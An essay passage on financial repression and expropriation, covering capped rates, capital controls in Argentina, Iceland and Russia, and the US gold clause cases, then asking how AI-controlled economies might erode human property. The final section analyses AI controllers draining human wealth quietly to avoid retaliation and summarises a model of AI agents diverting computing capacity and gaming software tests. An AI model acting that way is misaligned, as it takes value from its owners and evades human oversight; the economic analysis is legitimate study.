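At −21.5 percent a year, savers who stayed would lose half their money's purchasing power in less than three years. In years of negative real rates, these gains equalled about 41 percent of the Argentine government's revenue, compared with 10 percent in Britain. A mild loss that savers tolerate for decades can bring a government nearly as much as a severe one that drives most of them away.

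### How capital controls keep savers from leaving

Capital controls slow this flight by making it expensive or risky, and they can keep many savers' money in the country even if some people evade them. Ana loses about 2.4 percent a year at home. If she could earn 2 percent a year abroad for five years, she could pay up to 20 percent of her savings to move them and still break even. At a black-market dealer's fee of 15 percent, she would gain by moving them. If she needed the money in three years, she would break even at a fee of only about 12 percent, so she would do better to keep it at home.

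Rich countries once routinely limited how much money people could take abroad. From 1966 to 1970, British holidaymakers could take only £50 in foreign currency to most countries, and Britain kept its exchange controls until 1979. After the Second World War, even savers who got their money out had few better places to put it, because real interest rates were low almost everywhere.

Governments often impose capital controls suddenly in a crisis, whether or not they have capped interest rates. Savers keep the same balance but can no longer spend it freely.

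#### Argentina's deposit freeze

From 1991 Argentina kept the peso equal to one US dollar, and by 2001 most bank deposits were in dollars. That year, as people began to doubt that the banks could repay them, they withdrew about a fifth of all deposits. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos or dollars a week and restricted transfers abroad. People could still pay by card or cheque, so money could move between Argentine accounts, but little could leave the banks. The limits especially hurt people who lived on cash wages. Within weeks, deadly protests forced the president to resign, and the government stopped paying much of its debt.

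Early in 2002 Argentina abandoned its fixed exchange rate and converted dollar deposits into pesos at 1.40 pesos per dollar. The market rate soon passed 3 pesos. The government linked the converted deposits to consumer prices but made many depositors wait years for their money.

By the end of 2002, a $1,000 deposit had become about 1,960 pesos, worth roughly $580. Someone who had kept $1,000 in cash could exchange it for about 3,400 pesos. But Argentine consumer prices had risen by only 41 percent, so the depositor's 1,960 pesos could buy about 39 percent more in local shops than the original deposit could have bought a year earlier, if the depositor could withdraw them.

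Borrowers did much better because the government converted most of their dollar loans at one peso per dollar. It gave the banks bonds to cover the difference, at taxpayers' expense.

Some depositors went to court. In December 2006 Argentina's Supreme Court upheld the conversion but added 4 percent interest, which brought the total close to the original dollar amount. Depositors who had held out for five years recovered most of their loss, but many who needed cash sooner had already accepted less.

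This case comes close to seizure. Depositors kept their accounts, but the government replaced the dollars they were owed with pesos that were soon worth less than half as much.

#### Iceland and the case for controls

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, when their assets were about ten times the country's GDP. The krona lost nearly half its value against the euro that year. In November the government restricted the movement of money abroad, with support from the International Monetary Fund. Foreign investors held krona assets worth around 40 percent of GDP, and many wanted to take their money out.

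If the investors had all sold at once, the krona would have fallen further, and households and companies with foreign-currency loans would have owed even more in kronur. More expensive imports would also have raised consumer prices, which would have increased the debt on the many mortgages linked to the price index. Each investor had reason to leave before the others, though they would all get a better price if they left slowly. Capital controls can prevent such a rush, which benefits even some of the investors who are unable to withdraw their money.

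With capital controls in place, Iceland's central bank cut its interest rate from 18 percent in late 2008 to 4.25 percent in early 2011 without setting off another rush to sell the krona. The economy recovered, but this is only moderate evidence that the controls helped, since a weak krona and a tourist boom also contributed.

The government presented the controls as temporary, as Reinhart and Sbrancia noted, but it did not lift most of them until March 2017. For years, pension funds had to invest most new contributions at home, even though spreading the money across many countries would have been safer.

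Foreign investors also paid to leave, through a worse exchange rate. In June 2016 the central bank offered them one euro for every 190 kronur, when the ordinary rate was about 140, so those who accepted got about a quarter fewer euros. Those who refused faced restricted accounts with low interest, but in March 2017 the central bank offered them a euro for every 137.5 kronur. They received about 38 percent more euros per krona than those who had sold nine months earlier.

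#### Russia's accounts for foreign investors

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In March the Russian government began to direct dividends, interest and the proceeds of securities sales owed to investors from "unfriendly" countries into restricted ruble accounts, known as type C accounts. The investors could use the money to pay Russian taxes or buy Russian government bonds, for example, but they needed permission to take it out.

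The accounts therefore combine a capital control with a captive market for government debt. Rubles held in one without interest from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025 lost about a fifth of their purchasing power in Russia. The loss of access was far more serious. Many Western funds valued their Russian shares at or near zero in 2022, although they still owned them and the companies still existed.

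Western restrictions also froze small investors' holdings. Russia's finance minister said about 3.5 million Russians had lost access to foreign securities, many of them held through the Belgian clearing house Euroclear. They still owned shares in companies such as Apple but could not sell them or collect the dividends.

Iceland's controls served an economic purpose that ended with the crisis. The restrictions on Russian and Western investors began with a war, so these investors' access to their savings depends on a political settlement that most of them cannot influence.

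### Real rates and barriers at the start of 2026

Some features of repression returned to rich countries after the financial crisis of 2008. Spain's public pension reserve increased the share of its money in Spanish government bonds from half in 2007 to 97.5 percent by early 2013. European bank rules treated governments' debts in their own currency as risk-free, which encouraged banks to buy them. A 2013 banking crisis led Cyprus to limit withdrawals, card payments and transfers abroad, so for a time depositors could do less with euros in a Cypriot bank than with euros in a German one.

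Rules and real interest rates differed widely among three of the largest economies at the start of 2026:

| Country | What an ordinary saver could earn | Inflation in 2025 | Limit on moving money abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3.6% on Treasury bills | 2.7% | None for most savers |
| Japan | 0.2–0.3% on ordinary deposits at large banks | About 3% | None for most savers |
| China | About 1% on one-year deposits at large banks | About 0% | $50,000 of foreign currency a year |

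American savers could earn a positive real return before tax by buying Treasury bills, which anyone with $100 could do. Many instead left their money in savings accounts that paid less than half a percent and lost about 2 percent a year.

An American law passed in July 2025 resembles the old rules. It bars companies that issue stablecoins (digital tokens meant to be worth one dollar each) from paying interest on them, and it requires the issuers to hold safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt. The law constrains savers much less than Regulation Q did, because holders who want interest can sell their tokens.

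Japanese depositors lost nearly 3 percent of their purchasing power in 2025. Wakimoto (2026), in *JFR-rg*, treats Japan's low rates as financial repression that has helped the government carry debts of more than 240 percent of GDP. The central bank owned about half of the government's bonds and had held down ten-year interest rates from 2016 to 2024.

Wakimoto measures the "financial repression bias" as inflation minus the interest rate, which is roughly the real rate with its sign reversed, so every negative real rate counts as repression, whatever caused it. The Bank of Japan had kept rates low largely to end decades of weak demand and falling prices, and Japanese savers were free to buy foreign shares and bonds. Many did, though they risked a loss if the yen rose.

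China came closer to the post-war pattern. It removed the formal ceiling on deposit rates in 2015, but banks still followed official guidance, and the state owned the largest ones. With inflation near zero, one-year deposits still earned about 1 percent after inflation, so savers did not lose purchasing power. Any shortfall in their return depends on what a free market would have paid. If inflation rose to 5 percent and deposit rates stayed the same, depositors would lose almost 4 percent of their purchasing power a year. Those with large savings could legally move only a small part abroad each year.

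## When those in power erode claims and when they seize them

Rich countries twice ran up enormous debts in the first half of the twentieth century and got rid of them in different ways. Reinhart and Sbrancia find that governments dealt with most of the debts from the First World War and the Depression openly, by defaulting or making lenders accept worse terms. After 1945 the victorious countries mostly paid what they owed, but inflation and low interest rates reduced what the payments were worth.

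An open default is closer to seizure than to erosion, because the state cancels part of the lender's claim. A forced conversion replaces the claim with a different one. In November 1926, for example, Mussolini's government made holders of short-term Italian treasury bills take long-term bonds instead. People who had expected their money back within months had to wait years or sell the bonds at a loss.

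### Why governments changed their methods after 1945

Many interwar governments had little choice but to avoid high inflation, so the change may not mean that governments had learned to prefer inflation as the quieter method. Those on the gold standard had promised to exchange their money for a fixed weight of gold, so they could not let prices rise much. In the 1930s the median inflation rate in 21 of today's rich countries was only 0.4 percent a year. A government also cannot inflate away debt owed in another country's currency.

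By 1945 these obstacles were largely gone. Governments had lost access to foreign lenders during the Depression and the war, so they owed most of their debt to their own citizens in their own currency. Capital controls kept those citizens from moving their money abroad.

The countries defeated in the Second World War both eroded claims and seized them. West Germany's 1948 currency reform, imposed by the occupying powers, left savers with 6.5 new marks for every 100 old marks in the bank. Latin American governments also combined the two methods in the 1980s, defaulting on foreign debts and using repression, default and eventually hyperinflation against domestic lenders. A government's choice therefore depends partly on which currency its debts are in and whether its lenders can move their money elsewhere.

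### What voters notice

Reinhart and Sbrancia also suggest a political reason for erosion. Parliaments vote on income tax rates, but the cost of repression to savers depends on financial rules and inflation, which makes it "opaque to most voters." A government that needs to reduce its debt may prefer repression to spending cuts or a tax rise.

This argument is more convincing for capped interest than for inflation. Ana, the saver whose bank could pay only 2.5 percent, would notice that food had become more expensive, but she would have much more trouble working out that a free market would have paid her another $433. Voters notice rapid inflation, and German savers formed a party over it after 1923. Erosion avoids a political backlash only while inflation stays fairly low.

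Keynes favoured an open method of reducing Britain's debt after the Second World War, a one-time capital levy on what people own, though he thought a government was unlikely to adopt one. Suppose Ana has $1,000 in the bank and her neighbour has $1,000 in shares. A 10 percent levy takes $100 from each. If the government instead raises the same $200 by eroding the value of deposits, all of it comes from Ana. A government can also exempt small savers from a levy, but not from inflation.

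But a levy requires a vote, and officials have to value every farm and business. Owners who expect it have time to hide their wealth or send it abroad. They may also doubt that the government will impose it only once.

West Germany passed a wealth levy in 1952. Owners had to pay half of their 1948 net wealth over 30 years, which most could do from income. The money went mainly to people who had lost their homes or property in the war and the expulsions that followed. A democracy can take wealth openly, at least when payments are spread over decades and millions of voters benefit.

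#### Whether legislatures push governments toward quieter methods

Esberg and Perlman (2021), in *Covert Confiscation*, provide some of the best evidence that visibility matters. They studied 628 expropriations of foreign companies in 89 developing countries from 1960 to 2006. About 55 percent of those they could classify were overt, meaning the government formally nationalised the companies. In the rest, which were covert, governments either threatened owners into selling cheaply or accepting a worse contract, or let police or private groups take over a business without legal authority.

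When countries with stronger legislatures expropriated, they were less likely to do it openly. An overt method was about 24 percent less likely with a fairly strong legislature than with a fairly weak one. Countries with stronger legislatures also had fewer overt expropriations overall, but legislative strength had no clear link with covert ones. In 2012, for instance, Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked an attempt to nationalise a Canadian company's gold mine but allowed a commission to work on a new contract that would favour the state.

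A forced sale still ends the owner's title, so the study is not direct evidence about inflation or capped interest rates. Esberg and Perlman left out regulations that only made a business less valuable. The lack of a link with covert methods could also mean that the data were too noisy to show one. Still, the study makes it more plausible that governments under scrutiny look for methods they can deny or defend.

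### The American gold measures

In 1933 and 1934 the United States took people's gold and then reduced the value of the money it had given them in return. During a banking crisis, people were withdrawing gold to hoard it or send it abroad. In April 1933 President Roosevelt ordered the public to hand in most of their gold coins, bullion and gold certificates by 1 May in exchange for the same number of dollars in other money.

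Many bonds contained a gold clause, which protected lenders against a fall in the dollar's value by requiring payment in gold coin of a fixed weight. In June Congress cancelled these clauses and let debtors pay "dollar for dollar" in ordinary money. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt cut the gold content of the dollar by 41 percent, from 25.8 grains to about 15.24, so the gold in an old dollar was now worth $1.69.

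| What the owner had | What the owner received | Value of the same gold from 31 January 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 in gold coins | $1,000 | $1,693 |
| An interest coupon on a railway bond | $22.50 | $38.10 |
| A government war bond | $10,000 | $16,931 |

If the government had devalued the dollar before collecting the coins, it would have had to pay $1,693 for them. By collecting them first at the old price, it kept the gain. The April order was a seizure, but it paid owners the full official price. They lost out on the gain only later, when the government devalued the dollar and they no longer had any gold to protect them.

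#### The Gold Clause Cases

The owner of the railway coupon sued for the full $38.10. The owner's lawyer asked whether Congress, which also sets weights and measures, could let someone who owed a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.* (1935), the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the railway owed only $22.50, because the Constitution lets Congress regulate money and private people cannot escape that power by writing a contract.

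The majority gave weight to how common the clauses were. At least $75 billion of debt contained them. Enforcing them at the new gold price would have added about $52 billion to what debtors owed, close to the country's entire output in 1933. Railways and cities would have had to pay this out of income in devalued dollars, and many would have gone bankrupt. Not all bondholders could have collected, so $15.60 overstates what the cancelled clause was worth to the coupon's owner.

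In *Perry v. United States*, decided the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court treated the government's own war bonds differently, holding that Congress could not borrow money on a promise and then cancel the promise. But the bondholder, John Perry, got no extra money, because he had not shown that his $10,000 had lost any buying power. Consumer prices were about a tenth lower than when the government issued the bond in 1918. In August 1935 Congress barred most later claims of this kind from the courts.

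Four of the U.S. Supreme Court's nine justices dissented in all the cases, so the legal result was less certain than it may look today. Perry's case also shows how an owner can win on principle and still receive no compensation. By the majority's measure, a lender suffers no loss when a government removes protection against inflation while prices are falling.

### Why courts rarely treat erosion as a taking

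These cases rest on an old rule that a debtor can settle a money debt by paying its face value, whatever the money will buy. The rule makes ordinary business much simpler, since nobody has to recalculate every loan when prices change. But it leaves the lender with the risk of inflation unless the contract provides otherwise, and even then a legislature may cancel the protection.

The American constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. In the nineteenth-century Legal Tender Cases, which the *Norman* majority relied on, the judges held that this requirement covered only direct appropriation. The government does not compensate owners when a new tariff or a war makes their property nearly worthless. In 1834 Congress had removed about 6 percent of the gold from the dollar, which cost creditors a similar share of what they were owed, and nobody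 had thought of it as a taking.

Some courts have departed from the rule in extreme cases, as Germany's highest civil court did for mortgages in 1923. A saver who loses 2 or 3 percent a year has little hope of similar help.

#### How much an investor must lose

Investment tribunals can order compensation even if a foreign owner keeps title. But the state's measure must cause total or near-total deprivation, according to UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a survey by the United Nations trade and development agency. Tribunals also consider the measure's purpose and whether the state broke a specific promise, which carries more weight if it is in writing. A state that regulates in good faith for a legitimate purpose, without discrimination and in proportion to its aim, may owe nothing even when investors lose heavily.

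Ana's savings lose about 2.4 percent of their purchasing power a year. If near-total deprivation meant a loss of 90 percent, she would have to wait 95 years to reach it. She could not bring such a claim anyway, because investment treaties protect foreigners and Ana saves at home.

Tribunals sometimes award money on grounds other than expropriation. CMS, an American company, owned part of an Argentine gas pipeline business that had the right to charge prices set in dollars. Argentina converted those prices to pesos during its 2002 crisis. In 2005 a tribunal rejected CMS's expropriation claim because the company still owned and controlled its investment, but awarded it $133 million because Argentina had not treated it fairly. CMS had a treaty and specific promises about prices to rely on, which most bank depositors do not.

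### Broad rules and continued production

Inflation reduces the real value of every deposit and bond in the currency at once, without officials having to find out who owns what. An interest-rate cap needs only the cooperation of banks. Reinhart and Sbrancia cite research suggesting that mild financial repression can be a more efficient source of revenue than income tax alone in countries where some people evade much more of their tax than others. By contrast, the order to surrender gold depended on people bringing in coins they could easily hide, and some kept them.

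Such measures are also easier to defend in court when they affect many owners. South African law, for example, distinguishes expropriation from "deprivation," or limits on how people may use their property. Deprivation usually affects large groups more or less equally, while expropriation usually takes property from one person or a small group. Owners normally get no compensation for deprivation.

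However, a broad measure also hurts people whom a government wants to please. Inflation reduces the value of its own supporters' savings and of pension funds, while its opponents may be protected because they own land or foreign currency. If the government exempts its supporters, it needs a list of who they are, which a broad measure would otherwise not require.

Erosion also leaves businesses with their owners, who know how to run them. Peasants under war communism sowed less because they expected to lose the harvest, and the prospect of seizure can discourage investors in the same way. Across countries, a one-standard-deviation fall in expropriation risk is associated with about 72 percent more foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company takes a lasting stake in a business. Risks that would only lower the return matter much less. Safer countries may attract investors for other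 reasons, so the real effect of expropriation risk is probably uncertain, but investors seem to treat losing everything as a separate danger from earning less.

Financial repression has its own costs, since cheap loans often go to favoured borrowers. Rich countries still grew quickly during the decades when they used it most, so they did not suffer a collapse like Russia's, though they might have grown faster if markets had set interest rates.

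### When seizure is worth the trouble

A government that wants an oil field has to tax it heavily or take it, because oil prices tend to rise with other prices and so inflation cannot transfer the field to the state. Mines, oil fields and plantations accounted for about 41 percent of recorded expropriations of foreign companies in developing countries from 1922 to 2006, and oil alone for 18 percent.

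Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, in *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, find that governments are more likely to nationalise oil companies when prices are high and political institutions are weak. High prices make oil fields more valuable, and under many older contracts most of the extra profit went to the company. Nationalisation can happen even though it is inefficient. Both sides might do better if the company paid more tax and kept running the field, but the company cannot reliably promise to pay high taxes later, and the government cannot reliably promise to leave it alone.

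A state also loses less by seizing an industry as it becomes able to run it without the owners. In 1962, the year of Algeria's independence, its oil industry employed 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971 it had 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in those jobs, and that year Algeria took majority control of the French oil companies there.

Another reason to seize claims is that seizure is faster than erosion. At 2.4 percent a year, a government needs about 29 years to take half the value of people's savings. A ruler who expects to lose power in five years would get only 11 percent. Esberg and Perlman cite earlier work that found a leader's time horizon affects the risk of expropriation.

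Expropriations of foreign investment have been less common during economic crises. A government in trouble may need new loans, and if it seizes foreign investments, other countries can press the International Monetary Fund to refuse them. Local savers, such as Argentina's bank depositors in 2002, have no foreign governments to apply that pressure for them.

Seizure can also single out a group without hurting anyone else, as the Cherokees' experience shows. This advantage is smaller when savings are entries in bank records, because erosion can then target a group too. Russia's restricted accounts for investors from "unfriendly" countries, for example, reduced the value of one group's property without taking title.

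### How the number of nationalisations changed

The management scholar Stephen Kobrin began a systematic count of expropriations in developing countries after 1960, and other researchers have extended it to earlier and later years. The combined records contain 703 acts in 102 countries from 1922 to 2006. More than half took place from 1970 to 1976, with a peak in 1974–75. At the time, many countries had recently become independent and wanted control of their main industries, and raw material prices were high.

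The number of expropriations fell sharply in the 1980s. Minor (1994), in *The Demise of Expropriation as an Instrument of LDC Policy 1980-1992*, found that it kept falling in less developed countries and predicted that expropriation was unlikely to return as a major dispute in the near future. Expropriation became somewhat more common again from the mid-1990s but remained far below its 1970s level.

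Kobrin and Minor suggested that the decline occurred because some governments had already taken most of what they wanted, while others were disappointed with the results or had come to value foreign investment more. If the first reason is right, the decline is less reassuring for owners, because new investment gives governments more to take. The later increase fits that explanation, although high commodity prices may also have contributed.

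Esberg and Perlman find that covert and open expropriations rose and fell together. This is evidence against a general switch from nationalisation to forced sales and coerced contracts, since covert expropriations should then have increased as open ones fell. Governments may still have switched to taxes and regulation, which Esberg and Perlman did not count.

UNCTAD describes a shift in legal disputes from outright to indirect expropriation. Investors brought very few arbitration cases before 1995, compared with 60 in 2012 and 69 in 2013. But states had signed many more treaties that allowed investors to sue, so the increase doesn't show how much more often governments reduced the value of investments.

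### Why erosion may look more common than it is

No dataset compares how much owners have lost through erosion and through seizure. The nationalisation records count all forced takeovers in one industry, country and year as a single act, so the takeover of one small mine can count as much as that of a whole oil industry. The records also do not show how much owners lost after compensation. Estimates of losses from repression are in money, but they depend on an assumption about what interest rate a free market would have produced.

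Suppose a government nationalises an oil industry worth 20 percent of GDP and pays the owners half its value. The owners lose 10 percent of GDP, and the records show one act of seizure. If the government instead takes 1 percent of GDP a year from savers for ten years, the savers lose about the same amount, but the records show no such act. A historian studying the decade would find one year of seizure in the first case and ten years of erosion in the second.

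The choice of countries matters even more. Reinhart and Sbrancia's twelve countries include no communist states. Kobrin's original count left out Europe and Cuba, which took over nearly all American businesses on the island in 1960. The nationalisation records cover only foreign investors, so they omit what the Soviet and Chinese governments took from their own citizens and what Nazi Germany took from Jews. Some of the largest seizures of the century are therefore missing from both sets of figures.

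The threat of seizure can also do harm that doesn't appear in any count of seizures. Companies that expect to lose a factory may never build it. A country with no expropriations may therefore have very safe property, or so little foreign investment that there is little to seize.

Other gaps in the evidence make erosion look less common than it is. Newspapers are more likely to report a president sending soldiers into an oil field than a bank paying two percentage points too little interest. A company that loses a factory has good reason to publicise the loss and claim compensation, while a saver like Ana may never learn that she has lost anything.

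## Whether the reasons for erosion would apply in an economy run by AI

Governments have tended to erode claims when open seizure would have provoked voters, when their debts were in their own currency, and when savers could not easily leave. Writers on AI and property say little about whether these conditions would hold if AI systems did most of the work, so any answer is largely an inference from the historical cases.

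### How much leverage people would have

There is little point in hiding a loss from people who can't do anything about it. In an AI economy, people might still have some leverage through votes, the ability to switch off data centres, and a few jobs that machines did badly. The history of expropriation suggests that whoever controlled the AI systems would find erosion most useful while people kept some of that leverage, and seizure most useful once they had none.

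Suppose, for example, that people's property is worth $100 to those who could take it. Seizing it brings in all of that, but everyone notices and retaliates. Draining it slowly brings in only $40, but people have only a one in ten chance of noticing and retaliating.

| Damage people could do by retaliating | Net gain from seizure | Net gain from erosion | Most profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
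| $10 | $90 | $39 | Seizure |
| $100 | $0 | $30 | Erosion |
| $500 | −$400 | −$10 | Neither |

Seizure pays best if people could do less than about $67 of damage, and erosion pays best between $67 and $400. Above $400, leaving their property alone pays best.

People might have partial leverage only briefly. If those in power expected people to become harmless within five years, draining 2 percent a year would bring them less than 10 percent of the property by then. They might prefer to wait rather than risk discovery. Erosion is more likely if people lose their leverage over decades, or never lose all of it.

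AI owners might also want to keep one another from noticing takings, since Assadi argues that each would fear being next. But capable AI systems would be harder to fool than a busy saver, and a rule that clearly applied only to humans might not alarm them.

Governments have also favoured erosion because it leaves farms and factories with the people who know how to run them. How much this reason matters depends on what the owner does, as Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, and people live on a tax on it. A higher tax gives people more to consume now but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. The best rate is about 11 percent in a version where capital grows quickly and people care more about steady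 consumption.

In this model, people take the AI system's wealth slowly because the system makes it grow. An AI government would not have this reason to take passive human owners' capital slowly, since that capital would probably grow at least as fast under the government's control.

### Who would control money, taxes and shares

#### Human governments

People might keep control of the state even if they did hardly any work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would own. They expect people to go on voting, regulating AI and taxing these companies. People could then use the tools of erosion against AI wealth.

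But human governments have also eroded the savings of their own citizens, and the loss of tax revenue from wages would give them a new motive. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue while people are still the main consumers. An unexpected and lasting consumption tax works partly like a tax on existing wealth. At a tax rate of τ, it takes this fraction of what savings can buy:

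τ / (1 + τ)

A 25 percent consumption tax would leave a retired person's $100,000 savings balance unchanged, but the money would buy only $80,000 worth of goods. If the government returned the revenue in equal payments to everyone, people who spent less than average would gain, so the tax could still help most small savers.

An AI system that reinvested everything would pay almost no consumption tax. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favour taxing AI-owned capital directly once AI systems use a large part of output for their own purposes. A government that relied on consumption taxes for too long would take from human owners while AI owners' capital kept growing.

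#### Companies that AI systems manage

Delaware law requires company directors to be human, as Arbel and colleagues note, so an AI system cannot formally vote to issue cheap shares there. But directors who rely on AI for valuations could approve a low price without realising it.

The proposed AI-run companies would give owners a strong remedy against withheld dividends, because an owner could withdraw all the assets and close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful companies might instead let the AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a salary. This could be a fair exchange, but managers who set their own salaries could take value from the owners.

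An AI manager could also use the company's resources badly without anyone issuing a share or changing a contract. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an AI agent that divides computing capacity between profitable work and a task the owner doesn't want. For example, it might learn to pass software tests without writing software that works. The agent values both profit and its score on the unwanted task, so it diverts an amount of capacity *b* at which

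*m* × marginal profit = ψ / (*b*₀ + *b*)

Here *m* is the fraction of profit that the owner expects to keep after allowing for a possible economy-wide disaster, and ψ and *b*₀ describe how much the agent values the unwanted task. Suppose ψ is 40, *b*₀ is 10, and another unit of useful capacity earns $2. With no risk of disaster, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts 10 units to the unwanted task. If the risk lowers *m* to 0.8 and nothing else changes, it diverts 15. In the model, diversion also makes the disaster more likely, which can lower *m* further and lead to more diversion.

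Market prices discourage AI agents from moving away from useful work. When agents do less of it, firms hire fewer people to work alongside them, and wages fall. Lower wages make useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. This effect would probably fade in an economy where AI systems did nearly everything, because few people would earn wages. The prices of goods could still give agents some reason to do useful work, as they do in a version of the model with two industries.

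Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values for the model's parameters, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, because the AI models were in effect estimating how systems like themselves behave.

#### AI systems that vote

If AI systems could vote and greatly outnumbered people, they would legally control the treasury and the central bank. One fear in online debates about AI and property is that AI voters would tax people out of existence. A flat takes up space that could hold hundreds of racks of computers, so a tax based on the land's most profitable use could exceed what the flat's human owner could pay. AI voters could also tax matter, including the carbon in human bodies.

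The usual reply is that people could own index funds or scarce assets as well as their homes. These would rise in value as the economy grew, and a land tax might rise more slowly unless the land was especially scarce. Whether this works depends on the numbers. If a portfolio returns *R* a year and the tax bill grows by *k* a year, the owner can pay the tax forever with a portfolio worth

next year's tax bill / (*R* − *k*)

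Suppose the first bill is $5,000 and the portfolio returns 25 percent a year. If the bill grows by 20 percent a year, the owner needs $100,000 to keep paying it indefinitely. If it grows by 24 percent, the owner needs $500,000, and if it grows as fast as the portfolio or faster, no sum is enough.

The reply therefore works for people who have diversified wealth and face a stable tax rate. It doesn't help someone who owns only a house, and AI voters who wanted the land could raise the rate. AI voters might fear that a stronger group would one day tax them in the same way, but that fear would protect people less from a tax on something only people need, such as farmland.

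A heavy land tax would also be hard to challenge as an attack on people, because it has a respectable economic purpose. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and Korinek and Lockwood expect such taxes to become more valuable as income from labour declines. If AI firms used most of the valuable land and the government shared the revenue equally among people, most people would probably gain. They could lose if voters chose to spend the revenue on something else.

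### Whether AI owners would lose too

Inflation and cheap share issues take from everyone who holds the affected asset. If AI systems held the same assets as people, many of them would have reason to oppose such policies. No author in this debate has measured this effect, but simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on who owns what. If people own a fraction *h* of an asset, then for every dollar that a general loss of value takes from them, AI owners lose

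(1 − *h*) / *h* dollars

| People's share of the asset | AI owners' loss for each $1 taken from people |
|---|---|
| 9% | $10.11 |
| 50% | $1.00 |
| 90% | $0.11 |

People would be fairly safe in an index fund that held the same shares as most AI shareholders. An AI insider might still want to dilute those shares, because it would gain at the expense of all the other holders. But most of those holders would be AI systems, with better lawyers and more votes than people have.

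People would be much less safe in assets that AI systems mostly avoided. Suppose people kept their money in deposits and pension funds that held bonds, while AI systems owned computing hardware and borrowed to buy more of it. Inflation would then transfer wealth from people to AI systems without anyone having to single out humans. Foreign holders of American government bonds are already in a similar position.

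Separate accounts or share classes for humans and AIs would remove the protection completely. Russia's restricted accounts reduced the value of foreign investors' holdings while other owners of the same securities could still trade them. A company could likewise put all its human shareholders in one class and pay dividends only on another. Even a shared class protects people only if AI holders depend on it for their income. An AI manager that owned a few shares but received most of its reward as computing time might accept lower dividends in return for more computing time.

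Shared exposure can also restrain a controller of many companies, but not reliably. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the AI agents at many firms and recognises that diverting capacity raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt all its firms, but also lowers their wage bills. Bringing more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion.

### What fast growth would do to interest rates

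#### Why rates should rise

An AI boom could raise the free-market interest rate far above any level that governments faced after the Second World War. Savers would benefit unless a government capped the rate.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now. If most people expect this, there is less money to borrow and lenders can ask for more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, illustrate this with a standard formula for the real interest rate:

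*r* = ρ + *g* / σ

Here ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, *g* is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing they are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, the real interest rate is 2 percent when consumption grows 1 percent a year and 31 percent when it grows 30 percent a year. Fear that AI will kill everyone would also raise rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

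Chow and colleagues used data from inflation-linked bonds and from professional forecasts for 89 countries to show that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. But growth as fast as 30 percent would be far outside the range of these data.

They also describe cases where rates might not rise. If growth becomes very uncertain, people may save more in case things go badly. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. New goods could have a similar effect by keeping extra money as useful as it was before.

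#### Why rates could fall instead

The gains could also go mostly to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent.

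A saver with only safe bonds would keep the same purchasing power in that economy, but their share of total output would halve in less than seven years. No government would have capped interest rates, so the bonds would still pay the full market return. A zero real rate during an AI boom is therefore not enough to prove financial repression.

#### What bond markets show so far

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the US 30-year real interest rate at 2.75 percent. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what he would expect if investors were confident of explosive growth. Under the formula, with the values used above, a rate of 2.75 percent implies growth of only 1.75 percent a year.

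Rates have risen since. By August, real borrowing costs across major economies were at their highest in more than a decade (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). In mid-November, the ordinary ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.14 percent before inflation (El-Erian 2026, *The Weekly Look at the Global Economy and Markets*).

Explanations for the rise in bond yields differ. Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, quotes a JPMorgan strategist who thinks investors may expect an AI productivity boom. Heavy borrowing by AI companies could also raise rates. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November. A single week is weak evidence, since other news could have hidden AI's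 effect on yields.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied American bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models from November 2022 to December 2025. Surprisingly, long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner. Investors may have expected consumption to grow more slowly, but the falls also fit Maresca's model, in which AI makes shareholders richer without raising the return on safe bonds. They could also reflect AI making government debt safer by improving public finances.

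#### When a government would want a cap

Interest rates might rise well before economic growth does. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to own wealth before advanced AI arrives. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent.

Savers would be in danger while people were waiting for the boom, because governments would then be most tempted to cap interest rates. Suppose a government pays a real rate of 13 percent on all its debt while the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Even if taxes cover everything except interest, the debt doubles relative to the economy in about seven years. If the economy later grows by 30 percent a year and the real rate is 31 percent, the debt rises by less than 1 percent a year relative to the economy.

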